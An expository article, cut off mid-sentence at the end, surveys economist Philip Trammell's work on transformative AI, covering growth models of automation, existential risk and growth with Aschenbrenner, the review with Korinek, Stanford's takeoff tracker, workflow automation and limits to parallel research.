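# Philip Trammell's role in building the economics of transformative AI

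## Who is Philip Trammell, and how did he come to apply growth theory to AI?

Philip Trammell is an economist who studies how advanced artificial intelligence could affect economic growth, wages and humanity's chances of survival. Epoch AI, a research group that measures and forecasts AI progress, lists him as a senior researcher on its page *Phil Trammell*. He is also a research scholar at Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, where he works with the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones. His best-known work, written with Anton Korinek, is a review of the economics of transformative AI that circulated from 2020 and appeared in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026.

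The review first circulated about two years before ChatGPT, when few people outside a small circle were asking such questions. Economists had already been modeling machine intelligence and growth for about two decades, so Trammell did not found the subject, though readers who see his name in today's debates about AI and growth could easily think he did. It therefore takes some work to distinguish his contribution from earlier research.

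### Capital, labor and steady growth

Growth theory starts from a production function, a formula that gives an economy's output in terms of what goes into it. The usual inputs are labor (L), capital such as machines and buildings (K), and a term for technology (A) that makes the other two more productive. Hear This Idea's *Phil Trammell on Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview with a written companion, uses a version simple enough to work by hand:

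Y = A × KL / (K + L)

If A and L are both 1, one unit of capital gives an output of 0.5, nine units give 0.9, and ninety-nine give 0.99. Output never reaches 1, however much capital is added, because there is only one worker to use it. Trammell's example in the interview is an office where everyone gets a bigger and bigger desk. Economists call capital and labor "gross complements" in a case like this.

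If each input earns its marginal product (the extra output from one more unit of it), the formula also implies that the labor share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers, is K/(K + L). With one unit of labor, that share is 50% when there is one unit of capital and 90% when there are nine, so the scarcer input receives most of the income.

A more general formula lets the economist choose how easily machines stand in for people:

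Y = A(αKʳ + βLʳ)^(1/r)

Here α and β are weights, and the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other, equals 1/(1 − r). The desk economy has r = −1, so its elasticity is one half. When r is above zero, the elasticity exceeds one and capital and labor are "gross substitutes". Output then has no ceiling, and with enough saving, capital accumulation alone can keep it growing exponentially. The labor share falls toward zero, but wages still rise as long as r is below 1, because each worker has more machines to work with. At r = 1, machines are perfect substitutes for workers, and adding more of them does not raise wages.

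Industrial economies have historically fit neither case. Capital per worker has risen enormously, yet output per person has grown at a roughly constant rate and the labor share has stayed roughly constant. These two regularities are known as the Kaldor facts, after the economist Nicholas Kaldor. The textbook explanation is that technology lets each worker do more every year, so effective labor keeps pace with capital. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek ask how AI might break one or both regularities.

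AI could also change growth by doing research. Trammell told Hear This Idea that whether this leads to runaway growth depends on two opposing effects. Past discoveries make new ones easier, but researchers also find the easiest ideas first. He thought nobody knew which effect would be stronger once machines were as smart as human researchers. He thought economists were wrong to dismiss explosive growth, and pointed out that mould in a Petri dish grows at more than 2% a year. That example shows that no general law forbids fast growth, though it gives no reason to expect it.

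### What economists had done before 2020

Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that machines would soon replace all human labor. Formal models came later:

- Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), built a growth model in which machines first raise wages by helping workers and later push wages down by replacing them.
- Anders Sandberg, in *An Overview of Models of Technological Singularity* (2013), collected mathematical models of runaway technological progress, most of which did not spell out how AI would fit into a standard economic model.
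- William Nordhaus, in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (a working paper of 2015), worked out what economic data should look like if computing were about to set off explosive growth, and concluded that it was not near.
- Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Chad Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), modeled AI as the automation of tasks in both production and research, and showed how the tasks that machines do badly can hold growth back.
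- Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2019), examined when workers lose from machines that replace them and when redistribution could leave everyone better off.

So the main ideas already existed, and two of these economists, Korinek and Chad Jones, later worked with Trammell. Unlike them, he came to the subject through the question of how to give money away.

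### Oxford and the Global Priorities Institute

Trammell earned undergraduate degrees in economics and mathematics at Brown University and then a master's degree at Oxford, winning a thesis prize at each, according to his profile on the site of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. He stayed at Oxford for a doctorate in economics and became a research associate at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI).

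The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened at Oxford in 2018 as a research institute for philosophy, economics and psychology. By its own account, it worked on unresolved questions that matter to people who want to do the most good, with "good" understood impartially. In *Topics in Global Priorities Research*, the syllabus of an Oxford seminar, MacAskill and Tarsney (2019) gave the starting question as how someone can do the most good with a given unit of resources.

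On an impartial view, people who will live centuries from now count as much as people alive today, so it matters a great deal how rich they will be and whether they will exist at all. Economists use growth theory to reason about such long periods because it models an economy's whole future path.

Trammell came to apply growth theory to AI through his work on the timing of philanthropy. A donor can give now, or invest and give later, and the better choice depends partly on long-run returns and growth. In the 2021 interview he called this timing question his main topic and long-run growth, "including what AI might have to do with that", a further interest. According to Forethought's *Philip Trammell*, his work on timing also motivated the creation of the Patient Philanthropy Fund.

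GPI closed at the end of July 2025. Its publication list includes Trammell's papers on AI and on existential risk alongside Chad Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma*, and marks both men as research affiliates.

Trammell taught AI and growth at Oxford well before Stanford offered its course. From August 20 to September 2, 2022, he ran a summer school called "Topics in Economic Theory and Global Prioritization", mainly for graduate students in economics. It opened with a weekend of philosophical and mathematical background, followed by a week of macroeconomic theory and a week of microeconomic theory, with two 90-minute lectures a day. The planned topics included AI and growth, the link between growth and existential risk, population decline, the strategy of giving, and funding public goods.

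Trammell (2022) reported in *ETGP 2022* that 179 people applied for the course. He accepted 46, and 34 came for at least part of it, including 16 who were doing or about to start doctorates in economics. Of the 24 who answered a feedback survey, 18 wrote that the course might have changed their research plans, and six of those said it had or almost certainly had. One of the most common changes was a greater interest in growth theory. This is weak evidence of lasting influence, since people were reporting their intentions soon after a course they had enjoyed. Trammell's own interest may have been moving toward AI, since he planned to drop a lecture on quadratic funding, a method of matching donations to public goods, the following year and give AI and growth two lectures instead of one. The course ran again in 2023 but not in 2024, according to Forethought's *Topics in Economic Theory & Global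 Prioritization*.

In December 2024 Trammell still listed Oxford as his affiliation on papers. By January 2025, when he and Mazlish announced a summer course on transformative AI at Stanford, he was a postdoc at the Digital Economy Lab. He appeared on Epoch AI's podcast as a Stanford economist in October 2025, and his name appeared on several Epoch reports and newsletters from June 2026. By September 2026 he held both of his current posts.

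### Existential risk as a problem in growth theory

One especially clear example of a GPI question studied with a growth model is a paper on whether someone who cares above all about humanity's long-run survival should want technology to advance faster or slower. Leopold Aschenbrenner started the project. In 2019, while at Columbia University, he circulated a draft under his own name and thanked Trammell for "generous mentorship". Trammell joined as co-author for a later, rebuilt version.

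Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from the hazard rate, δ, which is the chance per year of a man-made catastrophe that ends civilization or ruins it for good. Cumulative risk, X, is the sum of the hazard rate over all future time, and the probability that no such catastrophe ever happens is e^(−X). Survival is possible only if the hazard rate falls toward zero fast enough to keep X finite.

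Suppose that the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A. This is "state risk": the danger comes from living in a world where, say, nuclear weapons exist. Cumulative risk can then be added up over levels of technology instead of over years:

X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

The speed of progress, dA/dt, is in the denominator. If a stretch of technology carries a hazard of 0.1% a year and society needs 20 years to cross it, the stretch adds 0.02 to X; at double the speed, it adds 0.01. Faster progress may raise the hazard next year, but it can't raise the total. Stopping is the worst choice, because the hazard then stays above zero forever and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to 1924. The hazard may have been lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

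This is close to plain arithmetic, and it gives no reason to think the hazard will ever fall. The economic part of the paper supplies one. A planner chooses x, the fraction of possible consumption that society actually enjoys, and gives up the rest for safety. Consumption is Ax, and the hazard is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1

where δ̄ is a constant. Better technology is therefore always more dangerous if policy stands still. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them, so the planner sacrifices nothing and the hazard climbs. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less and the future is worth more, and the planner gives up a growing fraction of consumption for safety. The hazard rises and then falls, in what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve for pollution.

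Whether it falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. In this model, humanity has a chance of lasting survival only if γ is greater than 1. With γ at 1.5, growth at 2% a year and a hazard today of about 0.1% a year, the hazard peaks in roughly 25 years and the probability of survival is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that probability by about 0.7 percentage points. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the parameters partly to make the curve easy to see.

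The paper shows that faster growth can also raise total risk, for instance when policy doesn't respond. Suppose safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, so that δ = A/(1 + t)². If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is 2 and humanity survives with a probability of about 14%. If technology instead grows like (1 + t)^1.5, it grows too fast for the safety measures, so cumulative risk is infinite and survival is impossible.

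The other case is "transition risk", where the danger lies in developing a technology rather than in having it, as with an untested AI system. The hazard depends on the speed of progress raised to some power ζ. If ζ = 1, each new technology carries the same risk however quickly it is developed, so without a policy response, speed doesn't affect total risk. If ζ is above 1, experiments are more dangerous together than one after another, and speeding up adds to total risk. With a good policy response, once society has begun sacrificing consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers risk even if ζ is above 1, as long as it is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). But that result assumes that one safety measure can cover every experiment under way, which is true of monitoring wastewater for new diseases but not of protective equipment that each laboratory has to buy for itself.

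The later versions kept the basic message but framed it more carefully. In slides for the economists' annual meeting in January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) noted that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down even where concern for the long term is not. In a new version of *Existential Risk and Growth* that December, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) asked which growth rate minimizes risk and concluded that it is typically positive and "may easily be high". Above that rate, faster growth increases consumption but reduces safety. According to a passage reprinted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation.

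The philosopher David Thorstad objected to the early version. *High risk, low reward* (2023) challenged the idea that humanity is passing through a short "time of perils" after which risk will fall. According to a *Summary* of the paper, Thorstad considered Aschenbrenner's model the best argument for that idea, but pointed out that the model made consumption the source of risk, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. Without the link to consumption, the model gave no strong reason to expect the danger to pass.

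Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that the rebuilt model is robust to this criticism, and they are right on the narrow point, since the hazard now rises with technology itself. But their result now depends partly on the condition β > α, which means that a society could always lower the hazard by holding consumption fixed and putting all its new productive capacity into safety. They defend the condition by noting that, if it fails, catastrophe is unavoidable at any growth rate unless consumption falls to zero. This is a fair defense of their claim about speed, but a weak argument that the perils will end, which is what Thorstad wanted to see.

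For AI, the assumption of good policy seems the weaker one. In an online discussion of the 2019 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, argued that states may spend on dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their result, and they say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies. In an October 2025 interview with Epoch AI, Trammell also raised a doubt about the wealth effect, saying that new goods can reverse the link between wealth and the willingness to give up consumption for safety. If there are always better things to buy, people may never see safety as the better use of their money.

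## What did the review with Anton Korinek contribute?

Most of the models in *Economic growth under transformative AI* come from other economists. Trammell and Korinek rewrote them in one notation and extended them to cases their authors had often left aside, such as growth that keeps accelerating. Aghion, Jones and Jones took AI's effect on growth more seriously than most economists, but concentrated on models in which machines can't easily replace researchers, partly because growth explodes when they can. Trammell and Korinek argued that economists ignored such cases out of a habit of studying only constant growth, and that plausible models don't require growth to be constant. This correction was useful because a newcomer to the literature could easily have thought economists had found that growth would stay constant, when they had only assumed it.

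### Korinek and the versions of the paper

Korinek is a professor of economics at the University of Virginia. He spent his early career on financial crises and turned to the economics of AI in 2015, according to *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026). He joined the university in 2018 and launched its Economics of Transformative AI Initiative in August 2025, as the Richmond Fed noted in an interview with him. By September 2026 he was also heading research on transformative AI at Anthropic.

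When the review first circulated, Korinek had already published on AI with Joseph Stiglitz, while Trammell was a graduate student. The acknowledgements don't specify who did what. Economists usually list co-authors alphabetically, but Trammell's name comes first here, which suggests that he did more of the work. He also wrote the 2023 note that proves the review's condition for explosive growth. The review takes its analysis of a natural resource in fixed supply from Korinek's paper with Stiglitz, and results on gradual automation from Korinek's later paper with Donghyun Suh.

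The Global Priorities Institute issued the review as a working paper in October 2020. In a February 2023 version, Trammell and Korinek addressed both economists and "singularitarians", people who expect runaway technological growth, and included a nine-page economics primer for the latter. The National Bureau of Economic Research, whose working papers economists read widely, issued a version in October 2023. Trammell and Korinek reworked the paper in September 2025, cutting the main text from 55 pages to 27 and the table of scenarios from 25 rows to 12. The final version appeared in 2026 in volume 18 of the *Annual Review of Economics*, pages 589–611.

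Trammell and Korinek also changed their conclusions. By 2025, they were more confident about the impact of automating production, including the production of machines, and more cautious about the impact of automating research alone. In the 2023 abstract, they wrote that sufficiently advanced AI was "likely to deliver both effects", meaning faster growth and a lower labor share. In the 2025 abstract, they considered production and research separately, writing that fully automating production would have both effects by itself, while automating research would speed up the transformation "but may not produce it in isolation".

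They also tightened their definition of transformative AI. In 2023 they counted AI as transformative if it broke either of the Kaldor facts, while in 2025 it had to make capital a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth on its own.

### Automating production

In the simplest case, machines can do everything that workers do, and output is

Y = AK + BL

where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B measure how productive each is. Since machines can now build machines, A is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

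Suppose that machines and workers each initially produce 100 units a year, so the labor share is 50%. Suppose also that A is 0.5 and that the economy invests 20% of its output in new machines that never wear out. Each unit invested adds half a unit to yearly output, so output grows by 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, a year. Growth doesn't slow down, because each new machine adds as much output as the first. After about 24 years, output has risen tenfold, from 200 to 2,000. Workers still produce 100, so the labor share has fallen to 5%, and it keeps falling toward zero.

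In this example A stays constant. But once labor no longer limits output, companies gain most by improving the machines, so A should rise too, which raises the growth rate. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that double in number in the first year and triple in the second. People could respond by saving less, but under standard assumptions about how they weigh present against future consumption, saving can't fall fast enough to stop the acceleration.

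Consumption can grow quickly while the labor share stays constant if machines can build machines without human help but consumer goods still need both labor and capital, with an elasticity of substitution of exactly one between them. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it depends so heavily on that exact value.

In another model, capital can be either equipment for workers or robots that replace them. As equipment accumulates, wages rise, and eventually a robot costs less than the labor it saves. If a third of income goes to equipment, companies start building robots once capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot that does one worker's job. Trammell and Korinek therefore expect full automation eventually, as long as it is possible at some price, even if AI stops getting cheaper.

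### Natural resources and new tasks

Real machines also need land, energy and minerals. Trammell and Korinek add an input in fixed supply, which they call land, and assume that it earns a constant share of income. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, so the growth rate g satisfies g = g_A + (share of capital) × g, where g_A is the growth rate of technology. Rearranged, this is

g = g_A / (1 − share of capital)

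If technology improves by 1% a year and capital's share of income is 33%, output grows by about 1.5% a year. If machines also replace labor, so that capital earns 95% of income and land 5%, output grows by 20% a year. Land stops growth from accelerating forever, but growth is still about 13 times as fast as before. This result depends heavily on land's share. If land earned 20% of income, growth would be only 5%.

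Trammell and Korinek accept the possibility that natural resources could halt growth, a common objection, but they doubt that this limit is close. If machines can't make up for missing resources, growth eventually stops and the owners of those resources receive nearly all income. But natural resources earn less than 5% of income today, and that share is not rising appreciably. People use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. Rare-earth metals are spread thinly through the whole crust, so miners can keep extracting them as long as there is enough energy.

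This is good evidence that there is a lot of room to grow, but growth of 20% a year would use it up quickly. Energy use that kept pace with output would grow 5,000-fold in about 47 years. Trammell and Korinek also note that other inputs replace energy much less easily over short periods than over long ones, and industries would have little time to adapt in an economy that doubles every four years. Later in the review, they consider a stricter resource limit and still expect a substantial period of accelerating growth before the economy reaches it.

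Another objection is that new tasks will always keep people employed. Trammell and Korinek assess this with a task-based model, which treats production as many tasks, some of which machines can do. In the version they take from Aghion, Jones and Jones, the tasks complement one another, and automation at first helps workers. If the fraction of tasks that need people falls from 40% to 20%, the same workforce can put twice as much labor into each remaining task. This is one possible explanation for why wages have risen alongside automation for so long. But once machines can do every task, they become perfect substitutes for workers, as in Y = AK + BL.

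New tasks could in principle keep delaying full automation. There were no web developers or data scientists a century ago, and Trammell and Korinek concede that anyone who counts only today's tasks may badly underestimate how far off full automation is. They answer that people have a finite set of physical and mental abilities, and that once machines have them all, they can also do any new task a person could do.

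The argument seems right about what machines could do, but customers may still want a person to do some jobs. Trammell and Korinek acknowledge this elsewhere in the review, citing Korinek's conjecture that people may remain in demand for childcare, sports, the arts, religious services and AI oversight. They also note that total spending on horses and sailboats has not approached zero, although motors took over most of their work. So some paid work could survive full automation, but the invention of new tasks gives no reason to expect labor to keep a large share of income.

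### Automating research

AI could also take over research while production still needs people. Trammell and Korinek study this with a semi-endogenous growth model, in which ideas get harder to find, so lasting growth needs a growing supply of research effort. Technology grows at a rate proportional to (∝) two terms:

g_A ∝ A^(−β) × L^λ

Here β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances, and λ measures how much discovery speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. Growth is steady when the rising number of researchers offsets the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Technology then grows at g_A = g_L × λ/β, where g_L is the population growth rate. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that λ/β is about 1/3, so population growth of 1% a year supports growth in output per person of about 0.33% a year.

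If machines do the research, capital replaces L in the formula. Better technology raises output, which pays for more machines, which do more research. With this feedback, the long-run growth rate is g_L × λ/(β − λ). On the same estimate, growth rises from 0.33% to 0.5%, a real improvement but far smaller than an industrial revolution.

The result changes a lot if λ/β is higher, and Trammell and Korinek give reasons it might be. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu (2024) argued that the average ability of researchers has declined as the profession has grown. AI developers could avoid this problem by running many copies of their best model. After correcting for this decline, Ekerdt and Wu estimate a ratio of about 3/5, in which case automating research raises growth from 0.6% to 1.5%. AI systems might also get around the limits of separate human brains by growing larger as well as more numerous.

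If the ratio is above 1, growth becomes hyperbolic, which means that its rate rises so fast that output in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. For example, a technology that doubled in one year, then in six months, then in three, and so on, would reach infinity after two years. This can't literally happen, but as Trammell told Hear This Idea, constant exponential growth can't continue forever either. He was interested in which path the economy might resemble until it met some new constraint.

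The ratio may already be above 1 in the industries that matter most for AI. Trammell and Korinek derive a ratio of about 5 for semiconductors and more than 1 for software. However, these figures assume that each industry's progress came from its own researchers. If chipmakers also benefited from advances elsewhere, the semiconductor figure is too high.

Even with a low ratio, automating research could bring a temporary burst of growth. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human ones. Those chips' computing capacity had been doubling about every ten months. Such a burst might speed up the invention of machines that automate production, in which case the effect on growth would last.

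Other forces could prevent a burst or weaken it:

- Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so there may be a maximum speed of research that no number of virtual researchers can exceed.
- Research may depend on information that only real economic activity produces. Millions of virtual Einsteins would then run short of data.
- An inventor profits only until someone invents something better. If AI makes inventions arrive too quickly, companies have less reason to pay for them, and growth could even slow down.

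### Automating both

The strongest effects come from automating research and production together. Suppose machines do all the research but only part of the production, and the population is constant. Then Y ∝ AK^α, where α is capital's share of income. Since capital grows in line with output, K ∝ A^(1/(1 − α)). Substituting this for L in the research equation gives

g_A ∝ A^(λ/(1 − α) − β)

If the exponent is positive, better technology raises the growth rate of technology, and growth is hyperbolic. The condition is therefore

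λ/(1 − α) > β

With α at roughly its present value of 1/3, λ/β has to exceed 2/3. The estimated ratio of 1/3 is well below that, and even 3/5 is slightly too low. But automating more of production raises α. At α = 0.5, a ratio of 3/5 is enough. At α = 0.95, when only land is left outside the loop, any ratio above 0.05 is enough. An economy could therefore automate all its research without an explosion, then cause one by automating more of its factories and offices.

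### Why wages could go either way

Total wages are output multiplied by the labor share, and under full automation output rises sharply while the labor share falls sharply. Wages still rise quickly if machines are imperfect substitutes for people. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. Immigrants with the same mix of skills as the existing population leave wages unchanged once capital has grown to match. If their skills are different, total wages for existing workers rise, though workers in the jobs immigrants do best may earn less.

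Wages can also fall, because robots compete with workers for capital. When robots become more productive, investors may buy more of them instead of equipment for workers. In a model where equipment earns a third of the income in the human sector, wages rise only if workers' productivity grows more than half as fast as robots' productivity.

Scarce land makes workers worse off because a growing number of machines and people must share it. If land earns 5% of income and all progress goes into improving machines, wages rise only if the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is below 20. Wages could therefore still rise with very capable machines, but they fall toward zero if machines are perfect substitutes for workers.

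The table shows the main long-run scenarios. In those where AI automates production, it assumes that technological progress mostly improves machines.

| What AI automates | Growth | Labor share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production, with machines as imperfect substitutes | Keeps accelerating | Falls to zero | Rise ever faster |
| Production, with machines as perfect substitutes | Keeps accelerating | Falls to zero | Stagnate |
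| Production, with imperfect substitutes and fixed land | Permanently faster | Falls to zero | Rise or fall |
| Production, with perfect substitutes and fixed land | Permanently faster | Falls to zero | Fall toward zero |
| Research only, λ < β | Somewhat faster if population grows | Probably stays positive | Rise with technology |
| Research only, λ > β | Hyperbolic | Probably stays positive | Rise with technology |
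| Production and research | Hyperbolic in most cases | Falls to zero | Rise or fall |

The conditions on λ and β are those in the main text of the 2025 revision. A footnote to its summary table gives a different ratio, apparently a misprint.

### What the review leaves open

Trammell and Korinek don't say how likely any of these scenarios is. In 2023, they referred readers who wanted a number to Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who gave about a 50% chance that growth would speed up at least tenfold if AI matched skilled people at all cognitive tasks this century. The models alone can't produce such a number, because they describe the effects of automation, not whether or when it will happen.

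The figures for research are especially uncertain. Bloom and colleagues could estimate the ratio λ/β but not the two parameters separately. If both are close to zero, adding researchers or machines would barely speed up discovery. The estimates are also based on human researchers, and λ and β might be quite different for AI.

Economic data haven't settled much so far. In September 2025, Trammell and Korinek reported that capital and labor were still gross complements and that growth was not rising. They added that an explosion starting in research might give little warning in ordinary economic statistics. That is a fair point, but it also lets supporters of the idea explain away almost any period when the statistics show no sign of an explosion.

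The review mostly leaves out inequality among workers and the risk that AI destroys humanity, though earlier versions suggest how growth models might help with that risk. Trammell and Korinek wrote that if production still needs human labor, humanity "can in principle impoverish any robot overlords by going on strike". They were more worried by models in which machines can multiply, do research and improve themselves without human help.

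## What has he added at Stanford and Epoch AI?

The review with Korinek is mostly about where automation could take the economy in the long run. At Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, Trammell has worked more on how such a change would begin and what could slow it down. According to the Lab, he and its director, Erik Brynjolfsson, study which macroeconomic trends should appear first and whether any have appeared yet. With Chad Jones and on his own, he studies how far research depends on experiments that must run one after another, and how the speed and order in which technologies arrive affect the risk of catastrophe.

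### The 2025 summer course

In August 2025, Trammell and Zach Mazlish, an Oxford doctoral student in economics, ran a two-week course at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, mainly for economics graduate students. AI and growth filled most of the timetable, which is on the course page, *The Economics of Transformative AI*. Three years earlier, the subject had taken up a single lecture of Trammell's Oxford summer school.

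An opening weekend covered production functions, substitution and the basics of growth. The first week followed the order of the review, from automating production to automating research to automating both, and ended with scaling, or how AI improves with more computing power and data. The second week covered models in which firms innovate to displace one another, then finance, the distribution of income and existential risk. Trammell gave most of the lectures. Brynjolfsson gave one on the productivity J-curve, the idea that official figures understate productivity while firms reorganize around a new technology and overstate it afterwards.

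The 48 students included 32 who were doing or about to start doctorates in economics, 13 who worked in research at universities or think tanks, two undergraduates and one doctoral student in computer science. Most strongly recommended the course. They also wanted more time to share research ideas, an introduction to AI itself, and more discussion of how AI's current effects on particular jobs relate to the models of full automation. The last request was fair, because a model in which machines do all the work doesn't describe what happens when they do only a small part of it.

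The Lab put the slides, exercises and recordings online, along with files that let other teachers edit the slides. It did not run the course in summer 2026.

### Looking for an economic singularity

In a paper, William Nordhaus proposed six tests for whether an "economic singularity", the point at which computing sets off explosive growth, is near. Trammell and Korinek updated the tests to 2025 and still found no sign of it.

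On June 10, 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab turned this kind of check into a public dashboard, the Takeoff Tracker. It launched two other dashboards at the same time, one on employment in jobs exposed to AI and one on how quickly people and firms adopt the technology (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). By August the Lab had renamed the Takeoff Tracker the Transformation Tracker.

The tracker keeps three of Nordhaus's tests and leaves out three, for reasons given in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*.

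| Nordhaus's test | What it would suggest | In the tracker? |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and labor become gross substitutes | Growth no longer depends on workers | No, because timely estimates are hard to make |
| Productivity growth rises | Technology is improving at an increasing rate | Yes |
| Capital's share of income rises | Income is moving from workers to owners | Yes |
| Capital rises relative to output | Machines are piling up faster than output | No, because the ratio could move either way |
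| Information technology's share of capital rises | Investment is shifting toward computing | Yes |
| More productivity growth escapes the standard accounts | Official statistics are missing more of the gains | No, because regular estimates are hard to find |

The disagreement with Nordhaus about capital and output follows from the model Y = AK, in which the ratio of capital to output is 1/A. If each unit of machinery produces half a unit of output a year, the ratio is 2. If better technology doubles that output, the ratio falls to 1. So the ratio might rise while companies build machines that can't yet do much alone, then fall once those machines drive growth.

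The Lab added other indicators. One is interest rates, which should rise before an explosion because people who expect to be much richer see less reason to save. Another is the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to owners of capital, including those of every supplier down the chain. At 100%, machines would be making machines without any paid human work.

Soon after the launch, the Lab rated seven of its twelve indicators as neutral, including interest rates and growth in output and productivity. It rated three as mild evidence of a takeoff and two as strong evidence: capital's share of income and the share of software and R&D in business capital.

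Those two ratings are weaker evidence than they seem. The Lab estimates a trend up to 2019 but compares recent figures with the level that the trend had reached in 2010. A share that rose throughout the 2010s and kept rising can therefore count as strong evidence, and the Lab's notes describe both series as continuing old upward trends. The Lab chose this baseline because it regards a persistent trend as evidence too, but the baseline can't separate AI's effect from whatever was raising those shares before. An indicator counts as at least mild evidence if it reaches the top 20% of its simulated range, so two or three of the twelve should do so by chance even if nothing has changed since 2010.

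The Lab saw no decisive evidence of a takeoff, and Trammell said the macroeconomic data still showed little sign of a rapid wave of automation. The Lab has promised a working paper on the tracker's method. Another paper, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar, Halperin and Trammell, was still in progress in August 2025, when it appeared on the course's reading list for the J-curve lecture.

In Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), Trammell and three colleagues calculated that official figures understated US GDP growth over the past year by about 0.3 percentage points. The accounts subtract the full price of imported servers but don't record Nvidia's American design work as an export. The understatement could approach two percentage points by the end of 2028 if Nvidia's profits keep growing at the same pace.

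GDP might be a poor guide even if it were measured perfectly. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, argued that economic theory alone is little help in predicting how full automation would affect GDP growth. GDP growth weights each product by its share of spending, so a huge increase in the output of old products adds little if people spend most of their money on new ones.

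Data on particular groups of workers may show changes earlier. According to payroll data in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators*, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI since the release of ChatGPT and grown in the others. Brynjolfsson and other colleagues began that work, and Trammell was not an author of the original study.

### Why automating half a job may save no time

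Trammell's working paper *Workflows and Automation* offers one explanation for why productivity growth has changed so little even though AI can do so many tasks. He illustrated the explanation with programming in a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity*.

Suppose a programmer spends four hours writing code and four hours debugging it, and then gets an AI that writes the code instantly. If debugging still took four hours, the AI would save four hours. But people understand code better when they have written it themselves, so debugging the AI's code may take longer. If it takes one and a half times as long, the AI saves only two hours. If it takes twice as long, the AI saves no time. If it takes three times as long, the programmer is better off writing the code by hand.

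Automating the first half of the job saved no time, but once AI can also do the second half, debugging, it saves all eight hours.

The model assumes that doing one task makes a worker better at related tasks. This could also explain why employers usually hire people for whole jobs instead of paying them by the task. Trammell calls a group of tasks linked by strong learning effects a "workflow". Automating the first few tasks in a workflow has little or no effect on output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks has a larger effect, because employers can then hand the whole workflow over to machines. If machines also learn by doing, and can cover a wider range of tasks than any one person, automating two jobs raises output by more than twice as much as automating one.

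On this view, we can learn little from weak productivity figures about how close a large effect is. But the figures would also be weak if AI were not very useful, so the explanation needs evidence about the learning effect itself. Trammell wrote that a paper by Shen and Tamkin had found "basically just that". *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, also offers some support. Its estimates leave out explanations of code that the AI has just written, because engineers who had written the code themselves wouldn't need them. The need for those explanations is a drawback of the kind Trammell describes, though METR did not measure how large it is.

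Early trials of AI coding tools fit the model too. Programmers starting a task from scratch finished 55.8% faster with AI, while 16 experienced developers working on projects they knew well took 19% longer with it, according to *AI's most important number has never been measured*. We would expect this gap if the tools deprive people of knowledge they would otherwise use. Other differences between the trials could also explain it, and the tools are now well out of date.

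The model may be most useful as a warning against extrapolation. If half the tasks in an occupation have moved to AI and output has barely changed, it would be a mistake to expect as little change from automating the other half. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar assumption about learning to study how automation affects workers' skills and their promotion to manager.

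### Would limits to parallel research delay an intelligence explosion?

At Epoch AI, Trammell continued his Stanford work on the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and produce better systems that do it even faster. The review had noted that some experiments have to wait for others, so research might have a maximum speed. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) adds that limit to the theory and examines how it would affect the explosion. An edition of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) from the same week called him the organization's head of economics.

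Standard models already assume that extra researchers get in one another's way. If doubling their number makes progress 40% faster, a thousandfold increase makes it about 30 times faster. But in such a model, research can still reach any speed with enough researchers. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them.

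The missing input, in Trammell's account, is "parallelization technology", the tools and methods that let researchers divide their work, coordinate it and put the results together. An accurate simulator of the factory would count, since it would let engineers test many changes at once. So would software that organizes a team of AI agents. In its simplest form, the idea is

effective research = the smaller of R and P

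where R is the amount of research effort available and P is the amount that current tools can put to use. If a company has tools for coordinating a million virtual researchers and runs a hundred million, the other 99 million add nothing until the tools improve.

Better technology also raises P, so the result depends on how quickly it does so:

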